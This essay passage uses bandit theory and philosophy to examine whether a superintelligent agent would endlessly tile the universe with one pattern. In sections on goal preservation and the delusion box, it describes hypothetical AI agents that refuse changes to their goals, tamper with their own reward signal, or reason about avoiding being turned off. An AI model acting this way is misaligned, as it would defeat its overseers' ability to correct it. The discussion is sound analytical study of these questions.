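Mathematicians call the row of levers with unknown rewards a multi-armed bandit, after the slot machines known as one-armed bandits. Suppose there are two levers and T plays. Each lever's rewards vary randomly around its average with a standard deviation of 1, and the two averages differ by d. The simplest strategy, explore-then-commit, is to try each lever m times and then play only the one that did better.

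Half of the trials go to the worse lever, which costs m × d. The chance of then committing to the wrong lever is at most e^(−md²/4), and that mistake would cost at most T × d. The expected loss is therefore no more than md + Td·e^(−md²/4), and this is smallest when

m = (4/d²) · ln(Td²/4).

If d is 0.1, the formula gives about 3,130 trials of each lever for a million plays, so exploration takes up 0.6 per cent of the total. For a billion plays, it gives about 5,890 trials of each, so exploration takes up only 0.001 per cent. A thousand times as many plays justify less than twice as much exploration, because the chance of a mistake falls exponentially with the number of trials.

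Levers that are harder to tell apart need more testing. With a gap of 0.01, exploration takes up 26 per cent of a million plays, but only 0.08 per cent of a billion. But if the gap is 0.001 and there are a million plays, the difference is too small to justify more than one trial of each lever.

To use the formula, the agent must know the size of the gap, though not which lever is better, and must fix the number of trials in advance. Garivier, Kaufmann and Lattimore (2016) studied what happens without these restrictions in *On Explore-Then-Commit Strategies*. Their example is a company that wants to know which of two website layouts earns more. It could test both until it was convinced and use the winner for the rest of the month, or it could remain free to switch at any time. The table gives the lowest loss each approach can achieve when T is very large, in multiples of ln(T)/d.

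| | Fixed number of trials, then commit | Test until convinced, then commit | Never commit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the gap known | 4 | 1 | ½ |
| Size of the gap unknown | No workable version | 4 | 2 |

Committing doubles the loss even when the agent can choose when to commit. An option that looks better early on may turn out to be worse, and an agent that has committed can't go back. In simulations with a gap of 0.2 that was unknown to the agent, the loss grew at a rate of about 2.98 with commitment and 1.59 without it, in the same units, which is close to the predicted factor of two. The cheesecake eater's permanent switch therefore isn't quite optimal if its tastings are noisy. A small change may fix this, since *Double Explore-then-Commit* (2020) shows that a strategy with two rounds of exploring and exploiting can match the best strategies that never commit.

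The figure of 2 in the table is a limit that Lai and Robbins proved in 1985. They showed that any strategy that does reasonably well whatever the two averages are must try the worse lever about (2/d²) · ln(T) times. With a gap of 0.1, that is roughly 460 more trials each time the total number of plays grows tenfold. An agent with no deadline would therefore never stop exploring altogether, but it would explore less and less often. It would check the worse lever about once every 20,000 plays between its millionth and ten-millionth plays, and about once every 20 million between its billionth and ten-billionth. In this sense capable agents might always need to explore, but exploration this rare would hardly satisfy someone who hoped for a universe full of discovery.

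An agent that values the near future more than the distant future may stop searching permanently, even when a better pattern exists. Rothschild (1974), in *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing*, showed that a seller who experiments optimally with prices may settle on the worse one for ever. Suppose the usual price earns 5 a day, while another earns an average of either 6 or 4 but varies a lot from day to day. After a bad run, the seller believes the other price is better with only a small probability, p. Trying it for another day has an expected cost of 1 − 2p. Even if that day revealed the true average, the seller would gain at most 1 a day from then on, with probability p. If each day counts for 99 per cent as much as the day before, that gain is worth 99p, so the trial isn't worthwhile once p falls below 1/101.

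The seller then returns to the usual price, which reveals nothing about the other one, so p never changes again. Just under one in a hundred sellers who stop at that point are wrong, and they never find out. If each day counted for 99.99 per cent as much as the day before, the seller would keep trying the other price until p fell to about one in 10,000. An agent could likewise fill the universe with a pattern that was only the second best of those it had tried.

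### Patterns nobody has tried

An agent with two levers knows what its options are, but a maker of cheesecakes or civilisations can always try another recipe and can never test them all. *Bandit Problems With Infinitely Many Arms* (Berry, Chen and colleagues, 1997) studies an endless supply of options that each succeed or fail on every play, with success rates spread evenly between 0 and 1.

One strategy is to drop an option for good the first time it fails and try a new one. Its long-run failure rate is about 1/ln(n) for n plays, or 7 per cent for a million plays. A much better strategy eventually commits to one option. For a million plays, the agent follows the same rule until an option succeeds 1,000 times in a row, then keeps that option for good. If it gets through 1,000 options without such a run, it goes back to the one with the best record. This strategy fails at most 0.2 per cent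 of the time, and no strategy can get below about 0.14 per cent. So even with endless options available, the agent does best to stop looking after trying far fewer than a million.

How long the search lasts depends heavily on how quality is distributed among patterns. Suppose an agent has R units of resources and uses s of them to search. Each unit of search reveals the exact quality of one random new pattern but adds nothing to the score. The agent then uses the remaining R − s units to copy the best pattern it found.

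If quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best of s patterns has an expected quality of s/(s + 1). The expected score is (R − s) · s/(s + 1), which is highest when s = √(R + 1) − 1, or about the square root of R. With a million units, the agent tries 999 patterns, and its expected score is 99.8 per cent of what it would have got by knowing a perfect pattern from the start.

Now suppose there is no ceiling and pattern quality has a power-law tail, meaning that the chance that a pattern is better than x is proportional to x^(−a). If a is 3, patterns ten times as good are a thousand times as rare. The quality of the best of s patterns then grows in proportion to s^(1/a), so the score is proportional to s^(1/a) · (R − s). As long as a is above 1, the score is highest when s = R/(1 + a), which is a quarter of R when a is 3. In that case, an agent with a million units that stopped after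 1,000 trials would get only about a fifth of the maximum score.

| Distribution of quality | Best share to spend on search, R = 10⁶ | Best share to spend on search, R = 10¹² |
|---|---|---|
| Ceiling, with quality spread evenly below it | 0.1% | 0.0001% |
| Ceiling, with a chance of x³ of coming within x of it | 1.3% | 0.04% |
| No ceiling, exponential tail | 7.8% | 3.9% |
| No ceiling, power-law tail with a = 3 | 25% | 25% |

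In the second row, patterns close to the ceiling are rarer, so the agent has to search for longer. More generally, the chance of coming within x of the ceiling may be proportional to x^β, as *Tracking Most Significant Shifts in Infinite-Armed Bandits* (2025) assumes. *Simple regret for infinitely many armed bandits* (2015) calls β the key parameter for deciding how many options to try. In the illustration, the best amount of search grows in proportion to R^(β/(1 + β)), so its share of resources shrinks towards zero as resources grow, whatever β is, though it may do so slowly. With an exponential tail, where each extra unit of quality makes a pattern rarer by the same factor, the share also shrinks, but very slowly.

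A capable agent would use its earlier trials to decide where to look next instead of choosing patterns at random, and it would often think about a design instead of building it. Suppose these skills make each unit of search a hundred times as productive. If quality is spread evenly below a ceiling, the agent needs only a tenth as much search. With an exponential tail, the saving is much smaller, and the best share of a million units to spend on search falls from 7.8 to about 5.8 per cent. With a power-law tail, the agent finds better patterns but still spends a quarter of its resources looking, so greater intelligence doesn't shorten the search.

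### Is there a ceiling?

Physical limits suggest that there is a best pattern. A paperclip needs some minimum amount of metal, so the number that can be made from a tonne has an upper limit. As far as physicists know, a region of limited size and energy can hold only a finite number of distinguishable arrangements. If an agent's score depends on the arrangement, there must be a best pattern of any given size.

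But a very high ceiling may make no difference for a long time. Suppose quality follows the power law with a = 3 up to 1,000 times the lowest quality, and no pattern can be better than that. About one pattern in a billion reaches the ceiling. An agent with enough resources for only a million trials is unlikely to get near it, so it should behave much as though quality had no limit and spend about a quarter of its resources on search. An agent with 10¹⁵ units could use one hundred-thousandth of them to make ten billion trials and be almost certain to find a pattern at the ceiling.

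Paperclips probably resemble the second case, because an engineer can calculate how close a design is to the limit. It is much less clear whether experiences or whole societies do. A planet's worth of matter can be arranged in a finite number of ways, but no agent could test more than a negligible fraction of them, and nobody knows how much better the best possible arrangement would be than the best one found. The replaying mind, which shares almost all human values, might therefore have reason to search for far longer than the paperclip maximizer.

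The same reasoning gives a rough check on the cheesecake eater. A galaxy like ours contains about 10⁴¹ kilograms of ordinary matter, so an agent that could turn all the matter in a billion galaxies into cheesecake would get about 10⁵⁰ one-kilogram cheesecakes. If tastiness is spread evenly below a ceiling, the agent should try about 10²⁵ of them, which would take less than twice the mass of the Earth. Using a whole galaxy makes sense if excellent cheesecakes are much rarer, with the chance of coming within x of the best proportional to x⁵. If tastiness had a power-law tail with a = 3, the agent would need a quarter of a billion galaxies for tastings. One galaxy is therefore a reasonable guess among many, and Yudkowsky and Soares present it only as an illustration.

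### Boredom as a by-product of good search

Tim Tyler, a persistent critic of Yudkowsky in LessWrong's comment threads, thinks the paperclip example proves much less than it seems to. He argues that boredom is a universal instrumental value because its main effect is to stop an agent from sampling the same region repeatedly, which any efficient searcher avoids. In his view, the paperclip maximizer seems to lack boredom only because Yudkowsky chose an example in which the agent has exhausted its search space. Some neuroscientists similarly describe human boredom as a signal that exploring has become worth more than continuing the current activity.

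Yudkowsky replied to roughly this point in a 2011 recording. He agreed that the trade-off between exploration and exploitation has a convergent solution, but said that it leads to a future people would regard as boring and worthless. Tyler complained that Yudkowsky had asserted this with hardly any argument. He added that his own boredom was purely instrumental, as far as he could manage it, and that he saw no reason why creatures with that kind of boredom should build a worthless civilisation. He also raised the objection about the vast experiments that galactic expansion would require, in a thread about Yudkowsky's paper *Complex Value Systems are Required to Realize Valuable Futures*.

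Much of this dispute comes from confusing the share of its resources that an agent spends exploring with the total amount. Tyler is right that the amount could be enormous. An experiment that requires a signal to cross the Milky Way and return takes about 200,000 years. An agent could run five million of these in sequence over a trillion years, and the smallest stars would still be burning. Even the modest cheesecake search, whose ingredients have less than twice the mass of the Earth, would involve ten trillion trillion different recipes, far more variety than humans have produced in anything.

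The share of resources spent on searching can still be tiny. When quality is spread evenly below a ceiling, the agent with 10⁵⁰ units makes 10²⁵ trials and 10²⁵ copies for every trial. An observer who lived during the search might see nothing but novelty for a million years, which fits Tyler's account. An observer at a random point in the agent's history would almost certainly see copying, which fits Yudkowsky's. Yudkowsky also has the stronger argument about exhausted search spaces, at least for agents with additive goals and a ceiling on quality. Such an agent stops searching when the remaining improvements are too small to justify the resources needed to find them, with nearly all the possible patterns still untried.

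A civilisation may explore a great deal without anyone enjoying the exploration. In his essay on boredom, Yudkowsky imagines aliens who spend their whole lives replaying one level of the best video game they have found, while AIs without consciousness do the drudgery of looking for a better game.

A comment in *Ivan Vendrov's Shortform*, a collection of short posts on the same forum, restates the convergence argument in terms of power. Agents that seek power will also seek novelty, because learning increases their power in expectation. But this reason holds only while an agent expects to gain more from learning than it gives up.

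Another critic points out that fruit flies and the coast guard both search by Lévy flights, and argues that a superintelligence would have a better version of boredom because it would have a better search algorithm. A Lévy flight is a random path of mostly short moves and an occasional very long jump, which keeps the searcher from getting stuck in one place. Under some conditions, it is the most efficient way to find scattered targets. But this result is about where to look next and doesn't help decide how much searching is worthwhile. A searcher that uses Lévy flights can still stop once it finds its target, as the coast guard does when it finds a lifeboat.

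The same critic suggests that a paperclip maximizer might always have interesting mathematics to do, since some problems are undecidable, meaning that no single procedure can solve every case. The agent would then never finish the mathematics relevant to paperclips. Another commenter replied that an agent can often avoid the hard cases or do without a perfect answer, and that play tends to become simpler as it approaches perfection. People who race through video games may spend years discovering the fastest route, but once they have it, they do best by repeating it. The reply seems right about agents with limited resources. If an agent has only a billion galaxies, it isn't worth using one up to prove a theorem that would increase output by one part in a trillion.

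### When the world keeps changing

The cheesecake eater can stop tasting because, by assumption, a recipe's tastiness stays the same once the agent has learned it. If tastiness drifted, the agent's old results would gradually become less useful. *Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in a Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards* (2014) describes this as a trade-off between remembering and forgetting. Using more past observations makes an estimate less noisy, but the older ones may be out of date. The agent does well to discard some of them, but must then explore more to replace them.

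The paper proves that the loss over T plays can be at least of order (KV)^(1/3) · T^(2/3), where K is the number of options and V limits how much the average rewards may change in total. If the average rewards never change, good strategies can keep the loss to the order of √T. For a million plays, ignoring the other factors, the two figures are 10,000 and 1,000. If V grows in proportion to T, so that change never slows down, the loss also grows in proportion to T, and the average loss per play doesn't shrink toward zero.

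In a changing world, how long conditions last matters more than how long the agent lives. *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Nonstationary Bandit Learning* (2023) constructs a world that resets at regular intervals and shows that the average loss per step is at least of order √(k/τ), where k is the number of options and τ is roughly how long conditions last. If conditions last a hundred times as long, this minimum falls to a tenth of its value, but it stays above zero as long as the changes continue.

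Suppose an agent is content with any option above some threshold and counts a loss only when it falls short. In a fixed world that contains such an option, its total loss can stay below a constant however long it plays. *On the Peril of (Even a Little) Nonstationarity in Satisficing Regret Minimization* (2026) proves that a single change in the environment is generally enough to remove this guarantee. If the environment has L stable periods, with L at least 2, the best achievable loss over T rounds grows in proportion to L · ln(T). The paper also finds special conditions under which the loss still stays below a constant.

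An agent will notice if its chosen pattern gets worse, because it keeps making that pattern, but it won't notice that a rejected pattern has improved unless it checks. *On Upper-Confidence Bound Policies for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems* (2008) proves that the less a strategy explores, the longer it may keep a poor choice after conditions change. An agent that tries its rejected options once every thousand plays will typically take about a thousand plays to discover an improvement.

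Suppose that every pattern in the search illustration gets a new quality, again spread evenly between 0 and 1, after each 10,000 units of spending. The agent should then spend about 99 units, or 1 per cent of its resources, on search after every reset. A larger total budget doesn't reduce this share, as it does in the fixed world. So an agent with an entirely monotonous goal can always need novelty, as long as its surroundings keep changing unpredictably.

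One critic of Yudkowsky looked for this effect in animals. Spiders, sea urchins and most fish seem to tolerate extreme monotony, while parrots, dogs and humans suffer from it. The critic suggested that the second group tend to live longer, have larger brains and face a wider range of conditions, so they have more need to learn. The evidence is weak because the critic judged tolerance of boredom mostly by how little the animals move, but it fits the idea that exploration is more useful in a changing environment.

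Parrots can't stop their environment from changing, but an agent capable of tiling galaxies may be able to. The same ability that would let it explore more widely could let it remove the need to explore. In the example with resets, the agent gets about 98 per cent of the score it could have had in a fixed world, losing 1 per cent to search and another 1 per cent because the patterns it finds are imperfect. It would therefore give up almost 2 per cent of its resources to stop the resets permanently. People already stabilise their surroundings on a small scale when they build greenhouses or control the temperature and dust in a chip factory.

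The agent could not prevent every change, such as stars burning out and distant galaxies receding beyond reach. But if it understands physics, it can predict these changes long in advance and plan for them without repeatedly testing its old options. Rivals who keep inventing things would be harder to predict, and if the agent couldn't eliminate them, it would have a lasting reason to keep exploring.

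## Whether the agent would notice the repetition and change its goal

An agent able to fill galaxies with copies of one pattern would know that it was doing so. It could read everything people have written about wasted lives, predict that its next trillion years would be just like the last, and rewrite its own code. People with far less insight leave jobs and marriages because they feel stuck, so it seems odd that a much cleverer mind would make the same thing forever without concluding that this was pointless. Yudkowsky anticipated this objection in *Value is Fragile*, on Read the Sequences, where an imagined critic asks why such a mind wouldn't "just notice that its utility function was wrong, and rewrite it".

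The dispute is about whether the agent would have any reason to change its goal. Someone who believes that tiling agents are possible can accept that the agent would notice the repetition and would be able to do so.

### The titanium-cube maximizer

In If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares reply with the example of a machine that wants to fill the universe with as many tiny titanium cubes as possible. Someone suggests that it give itself humanlike happiness. The machine correctly predicts that it would be happy after the change and would never want to go back. It also predicts that it would then spend some resources on happiness, leaving fewer cubes. It chooses whatever leads to the most cubes, so it declines. Yudkowsky and Soares think the same reasoning applies to curiosity and to the dislike of boredom.

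Suppose the machine could make 1,000 billion cubes as it is, and a version that enjoyed novelty would spend 1 per cent of its resources on puzzles and so make 990 billion. The machine can predict the pleasure of the puzzles, but pleasure doesn't count towards its score. If curiosity also led to methods that raised output by 2 per cent, the curious version would make about 1,010 billion cubes, and the machine would accept the change. But a machine that already calculates the value of information could find the same methods without the puzzles and make 1,020 billion.

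Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate the machine's perspective by imagining an alien who offers you a pill that would make you care about titanium cubes above everything else. After taking it, you would beg not to be changed back, because that would mean fewer cubes. Hardly anyone would consider this a reason to take the pill. A person would find the pill absurd, but a machine could reject the offer of happiness simply because it scores low under its current goal.

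This reply assumes that an agent judges every option, including becoming a different agent, by its current goals. In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, Häggström (2021) explains that a paperclip maximizer wondering whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal needs some standard for comparing goals, and the only one it has is the number of paperclips. The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked why it couldn't set that standard aside. Häggström answered that an agent that did so would never have been a paperclip maximizer. Its real goal would have been something like making paperclips until it found a worthier goal.

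That answer is right about maximizers as defined, but it doesn't show that a very intelligent mind could have a goal that stays fixed in this way. Häggström later concedes some circularity here.

Under the premise, an agent keeps whatever goal it has when it becomes able to rewrite itself, so the premise doesn't favour repetition either. An agent that already disliked repetition would refuse a pill that removed the dislike, however contented it would be afterwards.

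### When an agent has reason to change

Omohundro (2009) gives an early version of the argument for goal preservation in *AGI-08 Talk*. If an arsonist persuaded a book-loving machine to want to burn books, the machine would work against everything it had cared about, so it has good reason to guard its goal. Bostrom (2012) calls this goal-content integrity in *The Superintelligent Will*. He thinks it may be more fundamental than survival for software that can copy itself and switch bodies.

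Both allow exceptions in which an agent would change its goal. An agent might delete part of its goal to save storage space if it never expects to use that part. It might also adopt a taste for revenge and let others see it, to deter attacks. In Häggström's example, a stronger AI orders a paperclip maximizer to adopt the goal of preserving ecosystems. If the maximizer refuses, the stronger AI will destroy it and every paperclip it can find. If the maximizer obeys, the stronger AI will maintain a mountain-sized heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips. The maximizer obeys because that leaves more paperclips, although Häggström notes that it might refuse under one controversial theory of rational choice.

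A powerful civilisation that loved variety could make a tiling agent the same kind of offer. The agent might then come to value novelty for its own sake, but it would have changed to get more copies of its pattern, not because it noticed that its work was monotonous.

Designers might also build an agent that doesn't protect its goal. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) describes a way to modify any goal that doesn't include its own preservation so that an agent accepts updates to it. Such an agent could stop tiling if someone else updated its goal, but it wouldn't have tired of the work by itself.

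The exception that matters most for the replayed moment is an agent's preference about its own goals. Bostrom gives the example of an agent that wants to become motivated by compassion. Similarly, people who decide to have a child may expect to love the child for its own sake later, even if they don't particularly like children now.

Besides its morals, the replaying mind has almost all human "metamorals", by which Yudkowsky seems to mean the standards people use to judge and revise their morals. Some people who can't enjoy music wish they could, because they see what it does for others. A mind that lacked boredom might wish for it in the same way, or it might feel lucky to lack it, like someone who has never had hay fever. By its present standards, becoming capable of boredom would leave it worse off, since it would have to give up the best experience it knows for worse ones.

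Yudkowsky argues that human values, once destroyed, would not come back because nothing would be left that wanted them back. This is convincing for the paperclip maximizer, but in the replaying mind almost all of those values remain, possibly including a wish to be more like the people who share them. It could therefore judge a change of goal by its present goals, as the cube maximizer does, and still accept it. Yudkowsky doesn't describe its metamorals in enough detail to tell whether it would. The replaying mind is therefore a less certain example than the paperclip maximizer of an agent that never changes.

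### Reasons that could move any rational mind

Moral realists think some moral claims are true regardless of what anyone wants. Some of them also think that truly understanding such a claim gives a person a motive to act on it. Kant held that greater rationality brings both better moral insight and a stronger motive to follow it, whereas Hume thought that beliefs can't move anyone without a desire. If Kant is right, an agent's present goals are not its only basis for judging what to do. An agent that started out caring only about cubes could come to care about something else simply by understanding it.

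Häggström thinks the objection that the agent would change its goal defeats his argument only if three claims are all true. There must be an objectively true morality, any sufficiently intelligent agent must be able to learn what it is, and learning it must compel the agent to act on it. He is sceptical of this combination, which he calls the "Moral Realism Tall Order".

Saving variety also requires a fourth claim to be true, namely that the correct morality condemns endless repetition. Häggström points out that if morality consisted of maximizing pleasure, a machine that discovered this would have strong reasons to make hedonium. Several ethical theories still endorse repetition after careful reflection. If each of the four claims had a 70 per cent chance of being true, and they were independent, the chance that all four were true would be only about 24 per cent. These figures are made up,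 and the claims probably aren't independent, but the example shows how unlikely the combination can be even when each claim is likely.

Bostrom argues that even if some moral truths motivate anyone who grasps them, an intelligent agent might not grasp them. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends. He borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pains in the usual way, except for those that fall on a Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over the mildest ache on Wednesday. Parfit thinks this is irrational, but the man could still be an excellent planner. Similarly, a tiling agent might be superb at engineering but lack whatever faculty lets people grasp moral truths. The argument supports the possibility of such agents, but doesn't establish whether they would be common.

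The realist argument is stronger for the replaying mind, which already cares about doing right and so doesn't need moral knowledge to give it a motive. If repetition were objectively wrong and the mind could find this out, it would probably stop. But if there is no such truth to find, it could fully understand every human complaint and reply that the complaint comes from a capacity for boredom that it doesn't have.

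### Intelligence that can reflect on goals

In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (2021), the philosophers Müller and Cannon object without openly relying on moral realism. They think people who worry about superintelligence use "intelligence" in two senses. To escape human control, a machine would need general intelligence, an ability like ours but greater. But the claim that any level of intelligence can go with any goal seems true only of instrumental intelligence, the ability to find good means to a given end.

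Müller and Cannon use the example of a program that plays Go. Existing programs play far better than people and threaten nobody, because they consider nothing beyond the board. A dangerous version would have to think more widely and realise, for instance, that it can't win if someone turns it off, or that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent. Müller and Cannon ask why a machine capable of these thoughts could never think that some things matter more than winning at Go, and they see no principled way to separate the two kinds of thought.

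Häggström replies that a superintelligence could consider the thought that something matters more than winning at Go without accepting it. Intelligent people can consider whether the moon is made of green cheese, and their intelligence helps them conclude that it isn't. If "matter more" means "lead to more wins at Go", then nothing matters more to the program than winning, and a cleverer program would see this more clearly.

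Müller and Cannon anticipate this kind of reply. They say it assumes no goal is really better than any other, and that people who rely on this assumption should state and defend it. That is fair, but their own examples don't show reflection changing anyone's ultimate goal. They compare a foot soldier, who follows orders, with a general, who must keep reconsidering what the problem is and may decide to lose a battle. The general loses the battle to win the war, which was the goal all along. In their chess example, the adult who lets a child win cared about the child's enjoyment before the game began.

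Their stronger argument is that humans do sometimes revise their deepest goals. Häggström attributes this to confusion, since people don't know what they ultimately want and try different aims until one suits them. Bostrom likewise suggests that people often let their values drift because they don't know precisely what those values are. That may be right, but the clearest examples we have of general intelligence still have goals that can change. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) goes further, calling paperclip scenarios highly unrealistic because they assume an absolute separation between intelligence and values. This is mainly an argument about which minds are likely, and its strength depends largely on whether real agents begin with goals as well defined as a count of cubes. It doesn't rule out the titanium-cube maximizer, which reflects on its goal, understands the alternative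 and still has no reason to switch.

The case of the replaying mind partly supports both sides. The mind would agree that keeping a promise is better than breaking one, so it can have many of the thoughts that Müller and Cannon say the standard picture denies to the Go program. But it doesn't value varied experience over repeating the same experience, and reflection could lead it to the truth about nearly everything else people care about without changing that.

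### When the goal stops making sense

In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) considers an agent that, unlike the one discussed so far, stops knowing what its goal requires. An agent's ontology is its model of what the world contains, and an ontological crisis occurs when the agent adopts a new model in which its old goal is no longer well defined. For example, an agent trained in classical physics might want to keep a room at a certain temperature, which it understands as the movement of atoms. If it switches to a quantum model in which atoms are not clearly defined objects, it has to work out what its goal now means.

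De Blanc tests a translation method on a small case. An agent believes it is in a corridor with four places and wants to be at the right end. It can tell only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere between. Then it learns that the corridor has five places. A program matches the new places to the old ones so that each model predicts, as nearly as possible, what the other predicts about moves and observations. In the best result from ten runs, the ends match the ends, and the new middle place matches each of the two old middle places with a probability of about one half. The right end therefore has a value of 1 and every other place a value of 0, as one would expect.

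The same match gives a stranger result for other goals. If the agent had wanted to stand in the second place from the left, the second place in the new corridor would have a value of 1 and the third a value of about 0.5, even though the original goal didn't allow for partial success. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large models.

This is a gap in the argument for goal preservation, because an agent can't use its present goal to judge a new one if the present goal no longer gives an answer. A tiling agent might come out of such a crisis making something quite different, but nothing in the process favours variety. If the translated score still adds up over copies, the agent will again put all its resources into the pattern with the best yield.

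Hedonium is especially exposed to this problem because there is no agreed physical definition of pleasure. In a 2015 essay, Stuart Armstrong imagines a simple program that sets a counter called "happiness" to its maximum and keeps repeating that it is happy. If the words "happiness" and "suffering" swapped meanings, the same program would describe endless misery. Armstrong concludes that the label can't make the program happy, and that real happiness needs a mind whose thoughts correspond to something in its world.

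This could make hedonium much larger and more varied than its makers expected. A mind that enjoys remembering something must be able to form and use memories. One that expects something must be able to be surprised, and Armstrong worries that identical copies of a single expectation would be either always right or always wrong. A mind that values its freedom to explore would also need room to explore, which would be hard to provide in a universe packed with its copies.

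One reader objected that an animal might be just as happy as a person, so the necessary complexity could be quite low. The argument about expectations also seems weaker if the pattern is a long life in which some expectations come true and others don't, since an agent could copy the whole life. Even if Armstrong is right, a hedonium maker that accepted his argument would switch to richer minds because it had learned that its goal requires them, not because it had become bored. It would add only as much variety as happiness needed.

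### Seizing the reward signal

De Blanc mentions that defining the goal in terms of the agent's own inputs, such as a reward signal, would avoid ontological crises, because the set of possible inputs stays the same when the agent's model of the world changes. He finds this unsatisfactory because people care about changes in the world, and an agent may manipulate the signal instead.

*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) studies this with an imaginary device called a delusion box. It sits between the world and the agent's senses, and the agent can program it to change what comes through. An agent that maximizes reward, which ranges from 0 to 1, programs the box to deliver a reward of 1 at every step.

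Let p be the probability the agent gives to having such a box, and r the average reward it expects if it has one but leaves it alone. Using the box is worth more than p per step. Leaving it alone is worth less than pr + (1 − p), even if the agent assumes that a world without a box would always give the full reward. The agent therefore starts using the box, at the latest, when p rises above 1/(2 − r). This threshold rises from two-thirds when r is 0.5 to about 91 per cent when r is 0.9, so an agent that is already doing well needs to be more certain that it has a box.

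Other goals produce similar results. An agent that wants to predict its inputs correctly feeds itself a predictable sequence, and one that wants to reach a goal defined by its observations fakes the observations. Of the four agents in the paper, only the knowledge-seeking agent avoids using the box constantly. Ring and Orseau present these results more as arguments than as formal theorems, and their agents are idealised and couldn't run on a real computer. The results therefore show what these goals favour but don't predict what a particular machine would do.

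The reward-seeking agent only ever wanted the signal, so it hasn't changed its goal or made a mistake about it. Its future is also more monotonous than the replayed moment, because the agent only needs a number to stay at 1, while that moment at least contains a superb experience.

Agents whose goals concern the outside world can resist this. Omohundro compares a chess machine whose goal is to increase the number in its register of wins with one whose goal is to win actual games. The first can simply change the number, but the second gains nothing by doing so. The titanium-cube maximizer would refuse to tamper with its own cube counter for the same reason that it refuses happiness. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* recommends goals of this kind, which depend on the agent's model of its environment, but points out that the model must be accurate, because an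 agent that misunderstands its environment can get into trouble whatever its goals are.

Ring and Orseau also consider what happens if the environment can rewrite the agent's code. A rewritten version of the reward-seeking agent might stop using the box. Under the conditions they describe, the agent's best policy is therefore exactly that of an agent whose only aim is to keep its code intact. More copies of the signal would add nothing, because the reward can't go above 1. But as Bostrom notes, an agent that cares only about a small region of space still has reason to gather distant resources and build defences around that region. Such an agent might fill whole galaxies with fortifications to keep its reward from changing.

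## Whether endless copies of the best life would be a good future

Some people who have thought carefully about ethics believe that a universe full of copies of the best life, or the best moment, would be the best universe there could be. If a competent person can reason their way to that view, an agent that acts on it need not be stupid or broken, even if the view is wrong. This is a reply to defenders of novelty who may accept that a tiling agent is possible and would keep its goal, but still say that repetition on that scale must be a sign of a faulty mind.

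In Forethought's *The Saturation View*, a draft published in April 2026, the philosopher William MacAskill shows that the reasoning needs few assumptions. He dislikes its conclusion and proposes a new theory of value to avoid it. The draft grew out of work with another philosopher, Christian Tarsney.

### The case for hedonium

Someone who favours hedonium can argue that a moment of pleasure is good for whoever has it, and no less good because someone in another galaxy is having an identical one. A second identical moment therefore adds as much value as the first, and so does the trillionth. This makes the objective additive, so limited resources should go to whatever yields the most pleasure per unit. A person forced to live like this might hate it, but only because they would get bored, which hedonium never does. On this view, what matters is how good the future is for those in it, even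 if it looks dull to an outsider.

According to Qualia Computing's *Utilitronium Shockwaves vs. Gradients of Bliss*, a strict utilitarian can't give pleasure less weight for being far in the future. It therefore matters now whether anyone could ever launch a "utilitronium shockwave", which would spread through space, converting matter as it went. Some supporters would spare every solar system that contains life, and they would lose very little by doing so because nearly all matter is elsewhere.

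J. M. E. McTaggart used similar reasoning in the second volume of *The Nature of Existence* (1927). He compared a million years of a life rich in knowledge, love and pleasure with the life of something like an oyster, which is barely conscious and feels slightly more pleasure than pain. He concluded that the oyster-like life would have more value if it went on long enough. If the rich life is worth 1,000 units a year and the oyster-like life a thousandth of a unit, the rich life is worth a billion units in total, and the oyster-like life overtakes it after a trillion years. McTaggart expected some moralists to find this conclusion repugnant, but he didn't think that was a good reason to reject it. He had no special fondness for simple lives, and argued throughout his life that ultimate reality consists of loving spirits (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *John M. E. McTaggart*).

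*The Repugnant Conclusion*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, lists McTaggart among the forerunners of an idea that Derek Parfit later made famous. The idea is that for any population of excellent lives, some much larger population of lives barely worth living would be better. A hedonist who could choose any pattern would never make oysters, because they produce so little pleasure for their size. But the arguments for oysters and for hedonium both depend on the assumption that enough of a simple good can outweigh any given amount of a complex one.

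Many people who say they want to maximize pleasure probably imagine a great number of happy lives, but the most pleasure might not come from whole lives. Simulating the moment when someone accepts a marriage proposal, over and over, might take far less computation than simulating the relationship that led to it. The pleasure that takes the least computation might be a butterfly's as it sips nectar, and if so, a consistent hedonist would have to choose that. Someone who replies that pleasure counts only as part of a life is no longer a pure hedonist, because they must also value something else about lives. They could still want to fill the universe with copies of the best life.

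### Whether a second copy adds anything

All this assumes that two identical minds have two experiences rather than one. Bostrom examines the assumption in *Quantity of experience* (2006). Suppose two brains are in exactly the same state. According to the thesis he calls Duplication, they produce two separate experiences that feel the same, while according to Unification they produce only one. If Unification is true, a universe tiled with one moment of bliss contains only one such moment, and almost all the resources used to tile it are wasted.

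Bostrom defends Duplication by imagining someone who is deciding whether to copy a brain in severe pain. If Unification is true, the copy adds no pain to the world, so the pain gives them no reason not to make it. Nor would torture cause any new pain if it put the victim's brain in a state another brain was already in. Bostrom finds these implications far-fetched, and most people would probably agree. The same should hold for pleasure, since it would be odd if duplicating agony made the world worse but duplicating bliss didn't make it better.

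He also considers an infinite universe, which he thought likely on the evidence available in 2006. In such a universe, chance produces every possible human brain state somewhere, whatever anyone does. If Unification were true, nobody could cause pain or pleasure, because every possible experience would already exist. Unification would also make it hard to learn from evidence. Scientists measure the temperature of the cosmic background radiation at about 2.7 kelvin, but somewhere in an infinite universe deluded observers get 3.1. A reading of 2.7 is good evidence because such readings are much more common if the true value is 2.7. Under Unification, each possible experience would occur exactly once, so neither reading would be more common.

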